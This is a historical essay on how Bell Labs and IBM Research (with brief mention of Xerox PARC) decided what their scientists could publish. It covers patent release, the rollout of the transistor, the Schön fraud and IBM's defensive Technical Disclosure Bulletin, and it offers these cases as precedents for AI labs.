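# Publication policies of Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC as precedents for AI labs

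## Why would a company let its scientists publish at all?

A corporate laboratory is a research organisation that a company owns, funds and keeps separate from its product divisions. The first American ones date from the start of the twentieth century. *Defensive Disclosure under Antitrust Enforcement* (Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings, 2012) lists General Electric's in 1900, Du Pont's in 1902 and Eastman Kodak's in 1910. Many of the scientists came from universities, where researchers earn credit by publishing a result first, and they expected to keep publishing. The parent company needed patents and products, and sometimes needed results kept secret, so each laboratory had to decide which results to make public. AI companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic now face the same decision, and Bell Labs, IBM Research and Xerox PARC are three earlier cases to compare them with.

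### The three laboratories

Bell Telephone Laboratories, or Bell Labs, began work on 1 January 1925. It belonged to AT&T, a regulated monopoly that provided most of the telephone service in the United States, and AT&T's subsidiary Western Electric, which made the telephones and switching equipment. *Memories* (Noll, 2015), a history by a former Bell Labs engineer, gives a staff of over 14,000 in 1965 and over 24,000 in 1981. Only about 6% worked in the Research Area; most of the others developed equipment for the network. Bell Labs physicists invented the transistor in 1947, and a year later Claude Shannon, a mathematician at the labs, published the theory of information. In the 1960s Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson used a Bell Labs radio antenna to discover the cosmic microwave background, the faint radiation left over from the early universe.

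IBM sold punched-card machines and later computers. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings trace its research organisation through four stages: a laboratory in Endicott, New York, in 1933; a department of pure science after the Second World War; a San Jose laboratory in 1952; and the T.J. Watson Research Center, which opened in 1960. IBM employed 898 people with doctorates in research and development by 1960, and about 1,600 by 1986. Two of the research organisation's best-known results are the relational database, which stores data in linked tables, and dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the type of chip that most computers use as working memory.

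Xerox, which sold copying machines, bought a computer manufacturer in 1969 and opened the Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in California the next year. PARC researchers built the Alto, an early personal computer with a graphical screen, the Ethernet network for linking computers, and the laser printer. IEEE Spectrum's *Xerox Parc's Engineers on How They Invented the Future* (1985) put PARC's staff at about 350, including support staff, compared with roughly 25,000 at Bell Labs before the breakup of AT&T. That comparison exaggerates the gap in research. If Noll's 6% holds, the Research Area at Bell Labs had about 1,500 people, about four times PARC's total.

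### Four things to do with a finding

Suppose a chemist in one of these laboratories finds a cheaper way to purify silicon. The parent company can publish the method, patent it, publish it defensively to prevent others from patenting it, or keep it secret.

A published paper protects a scientist's claim to have been first, but it doesn't let the company stop a rival from using the method. A patent does, for a limited term (today usually 20 years from filing), but in exchange the company must describe the method in a document that the patent office publishes.

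Defensive publication means printing an invention without patenting it, so that nobody else can patent it. The company gives up exclusivity but secures its freedom to use the invention, which IBM called "freedom of action". Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings describe the typical defensive publication as a short technical description in a journal meant for patent examiners. It costs little to draft and often leaves out the names of the company and the inventor. A scientific paper can do the same job. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022), a review of 164 studies, cites evidence that companies' scientific papers threaten the novelty of patent applications more than conference talks or technical bulletins do. It also gives the example of the drug company Merck, which put data on human gene sequences into the public domain in 1994. This kept others from patenting genes that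 Merck might need for its work on heart disease and cholesterol.

A trade secret is commercially valuable knowledge protected only by keeping it from outsiders. Secrecy is cheap and has no fixed term, but it fails when a rival takes the product apart or a researcher changes employer. A rival who arrives at the same invention may also patent it and shut the first company out of its own market.

It is safest for a company to apply for a patent before its scientists publish. An invention must be new when the application is filed, and an inventor's own paper counts against novelty just as a stranger's would. In much of the world, including Europe, a paper published even one day before the application rules out a patent. American law gives inventors a year after their own publication to file, but that year is of little use to a company that sells abroad, since an application filed after the paper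 comes too late for Europe. The company can start with a single filing at home, because the Paris Convention, an international treaty, gives it twelve months to file in other member countries and claim the original date.

A company that wants patents can still be fairly open. It only needs to delay a paper until its lawyers have judged the invention and drafted an application. Trade secrecy is much harder to reconcile with a scientist's wish to publish, because the company can't make a published result secret again. If it keeps the result secret, it can still patent or publish it later, provided nobody else does so first.

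### What the company gets from a paper

A company can protect an invention by filing for a patent before it publishes, but that doesn't explain why it would write the paper at all. The economist Nathan Rosenberg raised a version of this question in 1990, and AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?* summarises his answer. Basic research is uncertain, and a company may struggle to keep the benefits, but Rosenberg argued that it can still be profitable as a very long-term investment, which favours established firms that can plan far ahead. He added that some major discoveries in industry came by accident from applied work, and that a company may have to take part in a research community to follow its work.

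Only the last of these points bears directly on publication, and Rosenberg wrote more about research spending than about papers. Rotolo and colleagues left his article out of their sample for that reason, though they borrow its image of research as an "admission ticket" to academic networks. *Published papers, tacit competencies and corporate management of the public/private character* (Hicks, 1995) addresses publishing directly. Much of what a laboratory knows is tacit, such as how to make an experiment work or which approaches have already failed. Nobody can buy this knowledge ready-made, so researchers in different organisations exchange it. In Hicks's account, a paper shows outsiders that its researchers know more than they have printed, and it builds the technical reputation they need before others will share knowledge with them. A company can therefore choose carefully what to print,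 and publishing a lot doesn't prove that it withholds little.

Rotolo and colleagues report that scientists share data and early findings more readily with people they expect to reciprocate, and that academics may exclude industrial researchers who never disclose anything. A paper can also interest university groups in a problem the company faces, so that they work on it at their own expense. Publishing can improve a company's reputation with investors and customers who cannot judge the science themselves, because when a respected journal accepts a paper, outside experts have in effect vouched for the company's competence. The business school IESE, summarising work by David Wehrheim, Stefano Baruffaldi and Markus Simeth, adds that disclosure can help a company sell its technology and can raise its share price.

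Rotolo and colleagues counted how often each motive appears in the literature. Access to outside knowledge comes up in 35% of the studies, recruiting and keeping researchers in 34%, reputation in 27%, support for a patent strategy in 21% and help with selling products in 17%. These figures show what scholars pay attention to, and are weak evidence of how much each motive matters to managers. For defensive publishing in particular, scholars have built many theoretical models but run comparatively few empirical tests.

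### What scientists give up in order to publish

Of the possible motives, economists have the most direct evidence for recruitment. Companies acted on this motive early, with General Electric starting its own technical journal in 1903 and AT&T in 1922. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings credit such journals with creating an academic atmosphere that helped attract people with doctorates. If scientists value that atmosphere, they should accept lower pay to work in it.

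This is hard to measure by simply comparing salaries, because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing different job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical centre and looking for a long-term post. According to Williams (2015), in *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for an MIT course, the main sample consists of 164 offers to 66 people, each of whom had more than one. For each offer, Stern recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed researchers to publish, how strongly it rewarded them for publishing, and whether they could continue their own projects.

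Two forces pull the salary in opposite directions. Scientists may accept less money for a job that lets them do and publish science. But contact with outside science may also make them more productive, and they may be able to bargain for part of the gain. In the model that Williams sets out, the wage is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ) · SCI

Here γ is the scientist's ability, β₀ is what a unit of ability earns in an ordinary research job, and SCI is 1 for a company that has adopted open science and 0 for one that has not. βₛ is the extra productivity from open science, φ is the share of it the scientist captures, and αₛ is the value the scientist places on open science. The open company pays a lower wage only if αₛ is larger than φβₛ.

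When Stern compared job offers made to the same biologist, science-oriented jobs paid less, and the difference was statistically significant. When he pooled all the offers without regard to who had received them, these jobs seemed to pay very slightly more, but that difference was insignificant. Williams highlights an estimate of −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, which she reads as a discount of about 20% (an exact conversion gives 17%). The result was similar when Stern left out academic jobs, so it does not simply reflect low university pay. If the model is right, the discount understates how much these biologists valued open science, because any productivity gain they captured in bargaining would have raised their pay.

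The figure comes from 66 biologists near the start of their careers, and it may not apply to a physicist at Bell Labs in 1950 or a machine-learning researcher today. Jobs that allowed publishing also tended to offer strong colleagues and a free choice of projects, which were associated with lower pay too, so publishing may not explain all of the difference. Williams also points out that the study doesn't show whether scientists accept less money out of love of science or concern for their careers. A young biologist might take the lower salary because published papers will help to win a better job later. This matters to the employer because a scientist with that motive will work for less only until a better offer arrives.

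Averages also hide large differences between people. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would require from companies that differed only in their rules on publishing. A significant share cared little about publishing, and some regarded it as a burden. A company could therefore hire people who do not mind being unable to publish and pay them almost no premium for it. But abler scientists cared more about publishing, so a company that recruits this way risks a weaker staff. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, a later survey of over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering, Sauermann and Roach (2014) again found that preferences varied. Rotolo and colleagues report from the same work that the premium for not publishing was higher among the candidates an ambitious laboratory most wants, those who thought themselves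 especially gifted or had trained at highly ranked institutions.

How much a wage discount is worth to the parent depends on how far the research is from a product. Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein built a model on this idea in 2008, with Stern's result as one of its premises. Williams illustrates it with a drug worth $10 billion that must pass through ten stages of research. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project has an expected value of $5 billion before the last stage, so salaries hardly matter and the owner wants everyone working on the drug. Before the first stage, the expected value is under $10 million. Salaries are now large by comparison, and the owner can gain by letting scientists follow their own interests in return for lower wages. The model contrasts universities with companies, but the same arithmetic applies to a parent deciding how academic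 its laboratory should be. It suggests that the parent gives up least by granting freedom in early research, and gives up more as a product approaches.

### The cost of informing rivals

Every useful paper also helps competitors. Economists call it a spillover when other firms benefit from research they did not pay for, and if those firms are direct rivals, the company that published may lose sales because of its own discovery. Even a defensive publication can backfire. Rotolo and colleagues note that a company behind in a patent race may publish to make the leader's invention harder to patent, and in doing so give the leader information that speeds its work.

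How much a company loses by publishing varies a great deal. Rotolo and colleagues list effective legal protection, little leakage of knowledge to competitors, and inventions for which patents and papers work well together among the conditions that make firms more likely to publish. A parent company with strong patents or few rivals loses little by releasing most papers. AT&T, with its telephone monopoly, was about as well placed as a company could be. A firm whose competitors can use a published method within weeks has much more to lose from the same paper.

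## How did a paper get out of Bell Labs?

In the 1950s a Bell Labs researcher who wanted to publish a paper needed consent from both their department head and the Patent Department. Ralph Bown, the vice president in charge of research and patents, explained the rule in a talk to newer members of his staff. The company magazine, *Bell Laboratories Record*, printed the substance of the talk in January 1954 under the title "Inventing and Patenting at Bell Laboratories".

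Bown was explaining a policy and didn't describe every stage a manuscript went through. The other stages are known from the recollections of people who worked at Bell Labs in later decades. Such gaps are common in the history of industrial research. The American Institute of Physics' *HOPI Final report*, which studied 15 companies including Bell Labs' later owner, found that records of research and development were often scattered and lost.

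### The steps

Researchers first recorded a result in a notebook. Noll, who worked at Bell Labs in the 1960s, recalls that every engineer and scientist received a bound, numbered notebook, and that a colleague had to read, witness and sign any entry that might be patentable. American law at the time gave a disputed patent to whoever had invented first, so a signed and dated page could decide the case.

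Researchers also wrote internal reports of their work, called technical memoranda. Noll says these counted in each person's annual merit review, along with published papers, talks and patents. Memoranda were therefore a normal product of research in the 1960s, though some papers may not have begun as memoranda.

The evidence that colleagues commented on drafts is later still. *Looking back on the Schön affair* (Natelson, 2018) describes the procedure at Bell Labs, where the physicist Douglas Natelson held a two-year research post from October 1998. His mentor, who was also his co-author, read the draft first. It then went to someone else in the division with no direct connection to the project. For all three of Natelson's first-author papers, this reader was the physicist Don Monroe. The reader was meant to improve the paper, and the company also used this stage to check for anything it could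 patent. Natelson points out that at a university he can send a manuscript to a journal without anybody's approval.

In the last two steps before submission, which Bown described, the department head gave the paper a "green light" and the Patent Department released it after dealing with any inventions in it.

| Step | Who describes it | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Witnessed notebook entry | Noll | 1960s |
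| Technical memorandum | Noll, as an item in merit review | 1960s |
| Comments from a colleague outside the project | Natelson | 1998–2000 |
| Approval by the department head | Bown | 1954 |
| Patent release | Bown; Natelson recalls a similar check | 1954; 1998–2000 |

Nobody in the table describes the whole sequence, and a physicist of 1954 may not have gone through all of it in this order.

Bown was responsible for both research and patents. So was William Baker, who ran the Research Area in the 1960s and also oversaw the patent and legal staff. If a researcher wanted to publish and a lawyer wanted to wait, the dispute could go to a single executive responsible for both.

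Bown also wanted the patent lawyers to work close to the laboratories. The Patent Department had once occupied a separate building in New York and done much of its business with the researchers by mail, which Bown thought made it easy to miss valuable inventions. He wanted attorney and inventor to plan the patent coverage of a new field together while the research was still going on. By the end of the 1950s, the patent attorneys had offices in a new building next to the main laboratories at Murray Hill, New Jersey. A lawyer who already knows the work can presumably clear a paper sooner, though Bown doesn't say how long a release usually took.

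### Bown's argument for publishing

Bown told his staff that patents were the principal reason a department head could approve a paper at all, though he admitted that many of them saw the patent release as an annoying hurdle to scientific freedom. Before a paper went out, Bell Labs could apply for patents on any invention that the paper disclosed or even suggested. It could then share the knowledge "without loss to ourselves".

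Bown connected this to the business of the Bell System, the group of companies made up of AT&T, its local telephone companies, Western Electric and Bell Labs. The Bell System sold a service, and it wanted to be free to use the best equipment anyone could design. It could get that freedom by inventing the equipment itself, by buying rights from other inventors, or by exchanging rights with them. Bown reasoned that a company that wants other people's ideas has to offer its own in return. He quoted a policy that an AT&T vice president had announced in 1949, under which anyone could have a non-exclusive licence to Bell System patents, for any use, on reasonable terms.

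Bown then qualified his argument, noting that every company can apply for patents but not every company lets its scientists publish easily. He said a company may be tempted to keep an invention quiet until it has worked out and covered all the obvious variations a reader might think of, or to surprise its competitors with a finished product. But he weighed these temptations against the reputation that comes with scientific leadership and the faster progress that follows when other people take up a new idea. He added that the Bell System wanted "only freedom to use" the best ideas, and called this a powerful factor in its thinking about publication.

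This qualification matters more than Bown acknowledged. If patents were open to everybody, they can't explain why Bell Labs published more freely than other companies. Patents made it safe to publish, but the parent company also had to accept less than exclusive control, and AT&T could do that with its telephone monopoly.

Bown did not treat publication as a right. "What we publish we decide in the interest of the System as a whole", he told his staff, and he expected the freedom to last only if it led to better work and more inventions. He was also trying to persuade new researchers to cooperate with patent lawyers. His talk is good evidence of the policy but much weaker evidence of how often managers refused or delayed a paper.

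Bown also explained why Bell Labs, unlike some companies, paid no bonus for a patent. Managers considered inventions along with a person's other contributions when they set salaries. Nearly a quarter of the inventions made at Bell Labs in the previous 25 years had two or more inventors, and Bown worried that bonuses would set colleagues against one another. Such rivalry would also have made people reluctant to show each other unfinished work, so drafts would have received fewer useful comments.

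### The transistor

The transistor, a small solid amplifier that later replaced the vacuum tube, is the best-documented case of Bell Labs releasing a discovery. John Bardeen and Walter Brattain, who worked in William Shockley's group, had a working device by 16 December 1947. Physics Today's *Demonstration of the transistor* describes it as half an inch high, made of germanium and gold, and able to amplify a signal about 100 times. The group showed it to the heads of Bell Labs on 23 December. Patent attorneys began documenting the work within days after Christmas, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Surface State Job*.

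Bell Labs then kept the invention secret for six months while its attorneys drafted patent applications and its physicists looked for other devices based on the same effects. In January 1948 Shockley worked out a different design, the junction transistor, which later proved easier to manufacture reliably. The company waited until it could cover the variations as well as the original, which is an example of the first of Bown's two temptations.

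Brinkman (2003), in *Integrity in Industrial Research*, reports that the transistor's inventors feared Purdue University would beat them to publication while Bell Labs was still preparing its patents. Purdue physicists had studied germanium during the war and had already observed some of the effects that made the transistor possible. The secret was also spreading inside the company. According to the Linda Hall Library's *The Transistor*, a committee that Bown had organised sent executives and technical staff a ballot in May 1948 on what to call the device, with "Iotatron" among the choices.

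Bell Labs filed Bardeen and Brattain's patent application on 17 June 1948, according to the Computer History Museum's *1947*. Six days later Bown demonstrated the transistor to a group of military officers. PBS's *Telling the Military* (1999) dates the briefing "June 23, 1949", but the year must be a misprint, because it also puts the briefing a week before the press conference of 30 June 1948. Bown and Mervin Kelly, a senior executive who later became president of Bell Labs, were afraid that the armed services would classify the invention, so they decided to inform the officers without asking for permission. Brattain said in a 1974 interview that the military "had to take action if they wanted to stop it". Some officers wanted to keep the transistor secret for a time, but none of the services objected.

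Bell Labs announced the transistor in New York on 30 June. It had applied for patents by then, but the patent office didn't grant Bardeen and Brattain's until 3 October 1950. PBS's *The Big Announcement* (1999) wrongly states that the patents "had been received" before the announcement. The application was enough to allow publication, because a paper printed after the filing could not count against it. *Physical Review* published three short papers by Bardeen, Brattain and Shockley in its 15 July issue. Bell Labs demonstrated the transistor to scientists on 20 July. Seymour Benzer, from the Purdue group, told Brattain afterwards that his group had had no idea of it.

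Seven months passed between the working device and the printed papers, all but four weeks of it before the patent application. Lawyers would have had far less to do for an ordinary paper, such as one on the magnetic properties of an alloy, so the transistor shows how long Bell Labs would wait to publish a major invention but is little guide to the usual delay.

Readers of *Physical Review* learned that the transistor worked and how its inventors explained it, but companies needed to know much more to make transistors in quantity. Bell Labs passed on that knowledge in stages, starting with a symposium at Murray Hill from 17 to 21 September 1951, organised with the military services. Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951) counts nearly 300 guests, including more than 100 from the armed forces and government agencies and nearly 100 from industrial companies. The material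 was "restricted", and every attendee was an American citizen or had military clearance. The speakers covered the physics of the transistor, the characteristics of experimental types, and circuits that used them. No title on the programme concerns manufacture. Morgan McMahon, who attended, wrote in *The Great Transistor Symposium of 1951* (1990) that the purpose was to "whet the appetites" of companies that might make or use transistors.

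The second symposium, in April 1952, was for companies that had paid $25,000 for a patent licence, roughly $300,000 in today's money. PBS counts 26 companies, while the Computer History Museum's *1952* counts 40. EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* explains the difference by citing Bell Labs' own history, which lists 26 American licensees and 14 foreign ones. PBS says the symposium lasted eight days, and *1952* says nine. Over 100 people came, and they also visited Western Electric's transistor factory. Bell Labs collected the material in two volumes called *Transistor Technology*, which engineers nicknamed "Mother Bell's Cookbook".

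Jack Morton, who led the development of the transistor at Bell Labs, favoured sharing because the Bell System could benefit from other companies' advances. Kelly agreed, according to PBS (1999), and because the government was pursuing an antitrust case against AT&T, he also wanted to show that the company shared its inventions. Looking back in 1954, Bown thought that inventing the transistor and publishing early had together done more for the laboratory's standing than either would have alone.

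### The Bell System Technical Journal

Bell Labs researchers could also publish in the *Bell System Technical Journal*, which AT&T had started in 1922. American Radio History's *The Bell System Technical Journal* records that the company's Information Department published the journal, with R. W. King as editor and a board of eight. It was a quarterly until 1951, then appeared every two months until 1964, and ten times a year after that. Claude Shannon published his theory of information there.

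The journal reached people well outside the company. Carl David Todd, later an engineer at General Electric, recalls in *Early Transistor History at GE* (2005) that he read an article about the transistor in it early in 1949, while he was still in high school. But AT&T controlled the journal, so an article there did less to prove a scientist's standing than one in *Physical Review*, whose editors had no connection with the company.

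When AT&T gave up its local telephone companies at the start of 1984, the *Bell System Technical Journal* became the *AT&T Bell Laboratories Technical Journal*, and a year later the *AT&T Technical Journal* (Beebe, 2023, *A Complete Bibliography of The Bell System Technical Journal*). It stopped publication in 1996, the year AT&T spun off its equipment business and most of Bell Labs as Lucent Technologies, and reappeared the same year as the *Bell Labs Technical Journal*.

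### Did anyone check that a paper was right?

Bown's talk was about property, and he didn't mention any check on whether a paper was correct. Two physicists who worked at Bell Labs remember a severe one. Giorgio Margaritondo was there from 1975 to 1977 and published more than 20 articles in refereed journals. In a 2003 letter to Physics Today, *Strict Internal Review May Curb Research Fraud*, he called the internal review "an unmitigated nightmare" and much tougher than the journals' own. He wrote that the pressure was to be right, and that a series of flashy results would have brought merciless scrutiny. John Rowell, a former Bell Labs director, also recalled a far more stringent internal review than universities had, as quoted in Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002).

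Both men spoke just after a scandal at Bell Labs and were comparing the lab with the one they had known, so they may have remembered the old days too favorably. Still, their accounts agree, and Margaritondo was describing something he had disliked at the time. Natelson remembers a milder check in the late 1990s, "a once-over" by one colleague.

The scandal concerned Jan Hendrik Schön, a young German physicist who came to Bell Labs in 1998 to work with Bertram Batlogg, a respected specialist in superconductors. Schön reported that he could make crystals of organic molecules behave as superconductors, lasers and extremely small transistors. Natelson lists about 16 papers by Schön from 2000 alone, many of them in *Science* and *Nature*, though Schön had no technician, students or postdoctoral assistant. Other laboratories spent two years trying to repeat the results and failed.

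In late May 2002 Bell Labs appointed a committee under the Stanford physicist Malcolm Beasley. Its findings appeared that September as Beasley, Datta and colleagues (2002), *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct*. The committee examined 24 allegations about 25 papers and concluded that Schön had committed scientific misconduct in 16 of the 24. It found six others troubling but not proved, and the remaining two had no clear connection to a publication. Bell Labs fired him at once. The committee cleared all his co-authors of misconduct, though it left open whether one of them had taken enough responsibility for the work.

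Some of the fabrication was crude. One paper plotted the electrical resistance of polythiophene, a plastic, against temperature for four densities of charge, and at the highest density the material appeared to become a superconductor. The committee found the numbers behind the graph in an early draft. Apart from a single point, the data for the two highest densities differed only by a constant factor of 3.96.

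### How Schön's papers passed

Someone reading a manuscript can judge the argument but can't easily tell whether the measurements took place. Schön made nearly all the devices and measurements alone, and the committee found that no colleague had witnessed any of the most important results. He hadn't kept proper laboratory records and had deleted almost all the raw data. He prepared a crucial insulating layer on a machine at his old university in Konstanz, Germany. Witnessed notebooks, which Noll remembers from the 1960s, would have made all this much harder. Natelson filled about eight notebooks in his 22 months at Bell Labs, but nobody asked to see them.

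The journals did no better, since their referees also had only the manuscripts. Donald Levy, the editor of the *Journal of Chemical Physics*, told Physics Today that referees have to assume good faith and that screening every paper for fraud would damage science. But Bell Labs had an advantage over any journal because experts in the same subject worked nearby. In June 2000 *Science* published a paper in which Schön reported the quantum Hall effect, a delicate behaviour of electrons in very clean materials, in an organic crystal. Several people at Murray Hill were authorities on this effect, including Natelson's mentor Bob Willett. According to Natelson, none of them had seen the paper before it went out, and neither Schön nor Batlogg had given an internal talk about it. Natelson doesn't know whether anybody at Bell Labs reviewed the many papers that followed.

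Some of this was due to trust in one senior man, Batlogg. He co-authored many of the papers and had recruited the chemist who grew the crystals. But he often travelled, and by September 2000 he had moved to a university post in Zurich. Lucent was also in trouble. Its share price peaked in December 1999 and had fallen by a factor of about 40 by 2002, while managers were busy splitting off part of the company and deciding which researchers would go with it.

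Managers eventually had doubts about Schön's work. Don Monroe, the colleague who had reviewed Natelson's drafts, served on Beasley's committee and saw the internal correspondence. His blog post *May 28, 2002* (2012) dates serious concern among managers to the summer of 2001 at the latest. They pressed Schön to help others reproduce his insulating films and told him that consolidating his existing work mattered more than announcing new breakthroughs. Yet that autumn Lucent issued a press release in which two of his managers praised the potential of his latest transistor. Cherry Murray, the director of physical science research, told Physics Today that management had learned of some problems in the autumn of 2001 and had attributed them to sloppiness and poor record-keeping. Whichever date is right, papers by Schön continued to appear, including one in *Science* in December 2001.

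The decisive evidence came from inside Bell Labs, but informally. *Engineering Ethics* recounts that several anonymous researchers there noticed matching graphs in different papers. In April 2002 they told Lydia Sohn, a Princeton physicist who had once worked at Bell Labs. She and Paul McEuen of Cornell found more duplicates in Schön's other papers and alerted the managers and the journals on 10 May. Bell Labs employed people who could catch the fraud, but its procedures hadn't put the papers in front of them before publication, and they took what they found to an outsider.

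Bell Labs had applied for six American patents on the disputed findings, along with corresponding patents abroad, and had to withdraw all the applications. A patent lawyer checks whether an invention is new and who owns it, but relies on the inventor for the facts. Patent review, even when it worked as intended, therefore gave no assurance that a paper was true.

### What Bell Labs changed

After the investigation, Bell Labs required researchers to post every manuscript on an internal server for colleagues to comment on. It also told them to keep and archive computer records that showed any changes, revised its guidelines for documenting inventions, and issued a statement on research ethics. A spokesman told CBS News that the laboratory was clarifying supervisors' duty to review all research papers, which suggests it had been unclear.

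The server let any expert in the company see a draft, which directly addressed what had gone wrong with the quantum Hall paper. It would have helped less with a result that nobody had witnessed, so there Bell Labs had to rely on the new record-keeping rules and on co-authors who looked at the experiment for themselves. Margaritondo thought the solution was to rely on peers and the direct supervisor, who know the work, and saw little use in involving senior managers.

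### Brinkman's defence of industrial research

Some physicists blamed the commercial setting. Robert Laughlin, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, had argued in *Truth Ownership and Scientific Tradition* (Physics Today) that pressure on employees of a troubled company can turn honest scientists into deceivers. William Brinkman replied in March 2003. He had been vice president of research at Bell Labs until he retired in autumn 2001, so he was defending his own management as well as industrial research.

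Brinkman denied that the company had pressed Schön for results. He wrote that Schön had done almost all the work in Germany while waiting for a visa, that Batlogg was about to leave, and that the company did not expect to turn the findings into products soon. He conceded that one could accuse managers of neglect, because they were paying more attention to applied research. He also argued that companies become cautious in a downturn and that fraud in business flourishes in booms.

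His account of where Schön worked is hard to reconcile with what others remember. Natelson used to greet Schön in the hallway at Murray Hill and knew which laboratory he worked in. Christian Kloc, the chemist who supplied the crystals, told Physics Today that he had watched Schön make measurements and work long hours at the lab. The argument about booms is also inconclusive, because Schön's papers appeared both when Lucent's share price was at its peak and when it collapsed.

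Brinkman's denial that managers demanded products from Schön was better supported, and Margaritondo agreed that outsiders misunderstood the pressures of industrial work. But a scientist can feel pressure without orders from managers. Goodstein's *In the matter of J Hendrik Schön* (2002) lists career pressure as a risk factor for misconduct. Schön arrived on a temporary appointment. Few people in that position received permanent ones, and his long list of papers helped him get one. *Plastic Fantastic* (2010), CERN Courier's review of Eugenie Samuel Reich's book about Schön, finds that she makes a good case that the laboratory's economic situation was part of the explanation. On this view, Lucent didn't need Schön's devices for its products, but its shortage of money gave the laboratory good reason to welcome famous results.

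Brinkman also rejected Laughlin's claim that a company can sell intellectual property only by keeping it secret. He wrote that patents let a company reveal its research without losing its rights. Bown had told his staff the same thing half a century earlier. Brinkman was more exact about the limits, explaining that Bell Labs published its research openly but did not reveal the detailed designs and processes used to make a product.

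## How did IBM choose between a patent, a disclosure and silence?

Bell Labs filed a patent application before publishing the paper. IBM researchers could also disclose an invention in the *IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin*, a monthly journal the company started in 1958 for the defensive publication of inventions it could have patented. A patent was worth less to IBM than to most companies because a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its patents to anyone who applied.

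### The committees and the points

IBM's researchers submitted their inventions to local committees of technical staff and lawyers, which decided whether IBM should patent each one, disclose it defensively or do nothing. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings reconstructed this system from published records and from interviews with three former research directors, a former general counsel and a leading inventor.

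A patent took the most work, because a lawyer had to draft the claims and argue them through the patent office. IBM could trade its patents or charge for their use, but for decades it didn't try to charge. Robert Dennard's basic patent on DRAM dates from 1968, and IBM knew that other companies were infringing its patents, yet it didn't enforce them or seek licensing income until the late 1980s. A disclosure took much less work than a patent, and doing nothing took the least, but doing nothing left the idea open for others to patent. A committee might reasonably do nothing about a trivial idea, or about a factory process that IBM wanted to keep secret, and an outsider couldn't tell which was the reason.

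IBM gave inventors three points for a patent, one for a disclosure and none for a scientific paper. The points counted towards career milestones called Plateaus. Disclosures earned an inventor more points per hour of work if a patent took more than three times as long. The former directors recalled that researchers did seem to prefer disclosures, because getting a patent took so much longer.

The committee made the final decision, but inventors chose what to submit and how hard to press for a patent. They also had an incentive to submit small improvements separately, since three disclosures earned as much as one patent. Bell Labs had avoided this incentive by paying no bonus for patents.

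IBM gave no points for papers, even though the laboratory hired hundreds of people with doctorates. A paper already earned its author credit outside the company, but few scientists elsewhere would have admired a Bulletin entry, so IBM had to reward those entries itself. The rule also gave researchers a reason to show the committee any invention in a manuscript before sending the manuscript out. IBM recognised scientific work in other ways, such as naming its most exceptional researchers IBM Fellows from 1962. In 1976 it gave the title to Ted Codd, who was known for his papers on databases.

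### From one in four to four in five

Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings counted IBM's patents and Bulletin entries over four decades, until the Bulletin ended in 1998. The table shows three of those years, and its last column applies the three-to-one weights to the counts, as if each invention earned points only once.

| Year | Patents | Bulletin disclosures | Disclosures as a share of both | Share of points from disclosures |
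|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 378 | 119 | 24% | 9% |
| 1967 | 439 | 1,143 | 72% | 46% |
| 1990 | about 1,060 | 4,229 | about 80% | about 57% |

The 1990 patent figure is estimated from the statement that IBM patented just one in five reported inventions that year, when disclosures peaked. Soon afterwards, IBM started to wind down the disclosure programme and patent far more.

IBM's patents rose by only 16% between 1958 and 1967, while its disclosures rose almost tenfold. The research staff grew quickly after 1958, but that alone can't explain the difference, because more researchers should mean more inventions of every kind. So the committees must have been sending a larger share of inventions to the Bulletin, or inventors must have been submitting many ideas that nobody would have thought worth patenting.

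Disclosures jumped again in 1970. Among people who held IBM patents in semiconductor manufacturing, the number rose from 54 in 1969 to 201 a year later and peaked at 247 in 1989. Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings attribute the 1970 jump to the antitrust suit that the government filed in early 1969.

These shares leave out every invention that a committee neither patented nor disclosed. The table therefore shows IBM moving from patents to disclosures, but not whether the company became more or less secretive. If the committees had kept 500 inventions a year secret in 1958 and 2,000 a year in 1990, the percentages would be the same.

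### A Bulletin entry and a research paper

The IBM Technical Disclosure Bulletin was a poor substitute for a scientific journal. An entry meant for patent examiners had to be dated and clear enough for a specialist to follow. It could be short because it didn't need to explain why the invention worked, compare it with other people's results or persuade a referee. An IBM committee decided what went in, so an entry was no evidence that outside experts thought well of the work.

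The Bulletin printed researchers' names until 1985, then left them out, so Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings had to recover the later names from a commercial database. An anonymous entry blocks a patent as well as a signed one does, but it does nothing for the inventor's reputation and little for the company's standing among scientists.

IBM also started the *IBM Journal of Research and Development* in 1957, and its scientists wrote for outside journals and conferences. The number of Bulletin entries therefore reflects IBM's patent strategy and is a poor guide to how much science it published.

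### Did IBM disclose only its weaker inventions?

Bhaskarabhatla and Pennings argue that IBM disclosed good inventions as well as lesser ones. About 9.5% of the inventors with at least one disclosure also held a patent that ranked in the top tenth by citations from later patents. This group produced 21.5% of the disclosures, an average of 7.4 each. The inventors with no patents, just over half of the total, averaged 1.8. IBM Fellows also disclosed more in the 1970s and 1980s than they had before. By contrast, one answer in a survey the paper cites, of 44 patent professionals at 37 German industrial firms, was roughly that companies patent their best ideas and disclose the rest.

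This evidence is about inventors, and an engineer with one famous patent might have sent seven weaker ideas to the Bulletin. *Open disclosure using invention pledges* (Bhaskarabhatla, Deng and Liu, 2024) compared patents that cite IBM's disclosures with similar patents that don't, and found that the citing patents tended to be of higher quality. This suggests that the Bulletin wasn't filled with ideas IBM had rejected as weak, though the comparison covers only disclosures that somebody cited, which are probably the better ones.

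The same study found that IBM's own patents cited its disclosures about two years earlier, on average, than other companies' patents did. IBM gave up exclusive rights to these inventions but seems to have kept a head start in building on them, which makes the policy look less generous. A company that already has the people, equipment and related projects can use a disclosed idea sooner than a rival that reads it in a journal.

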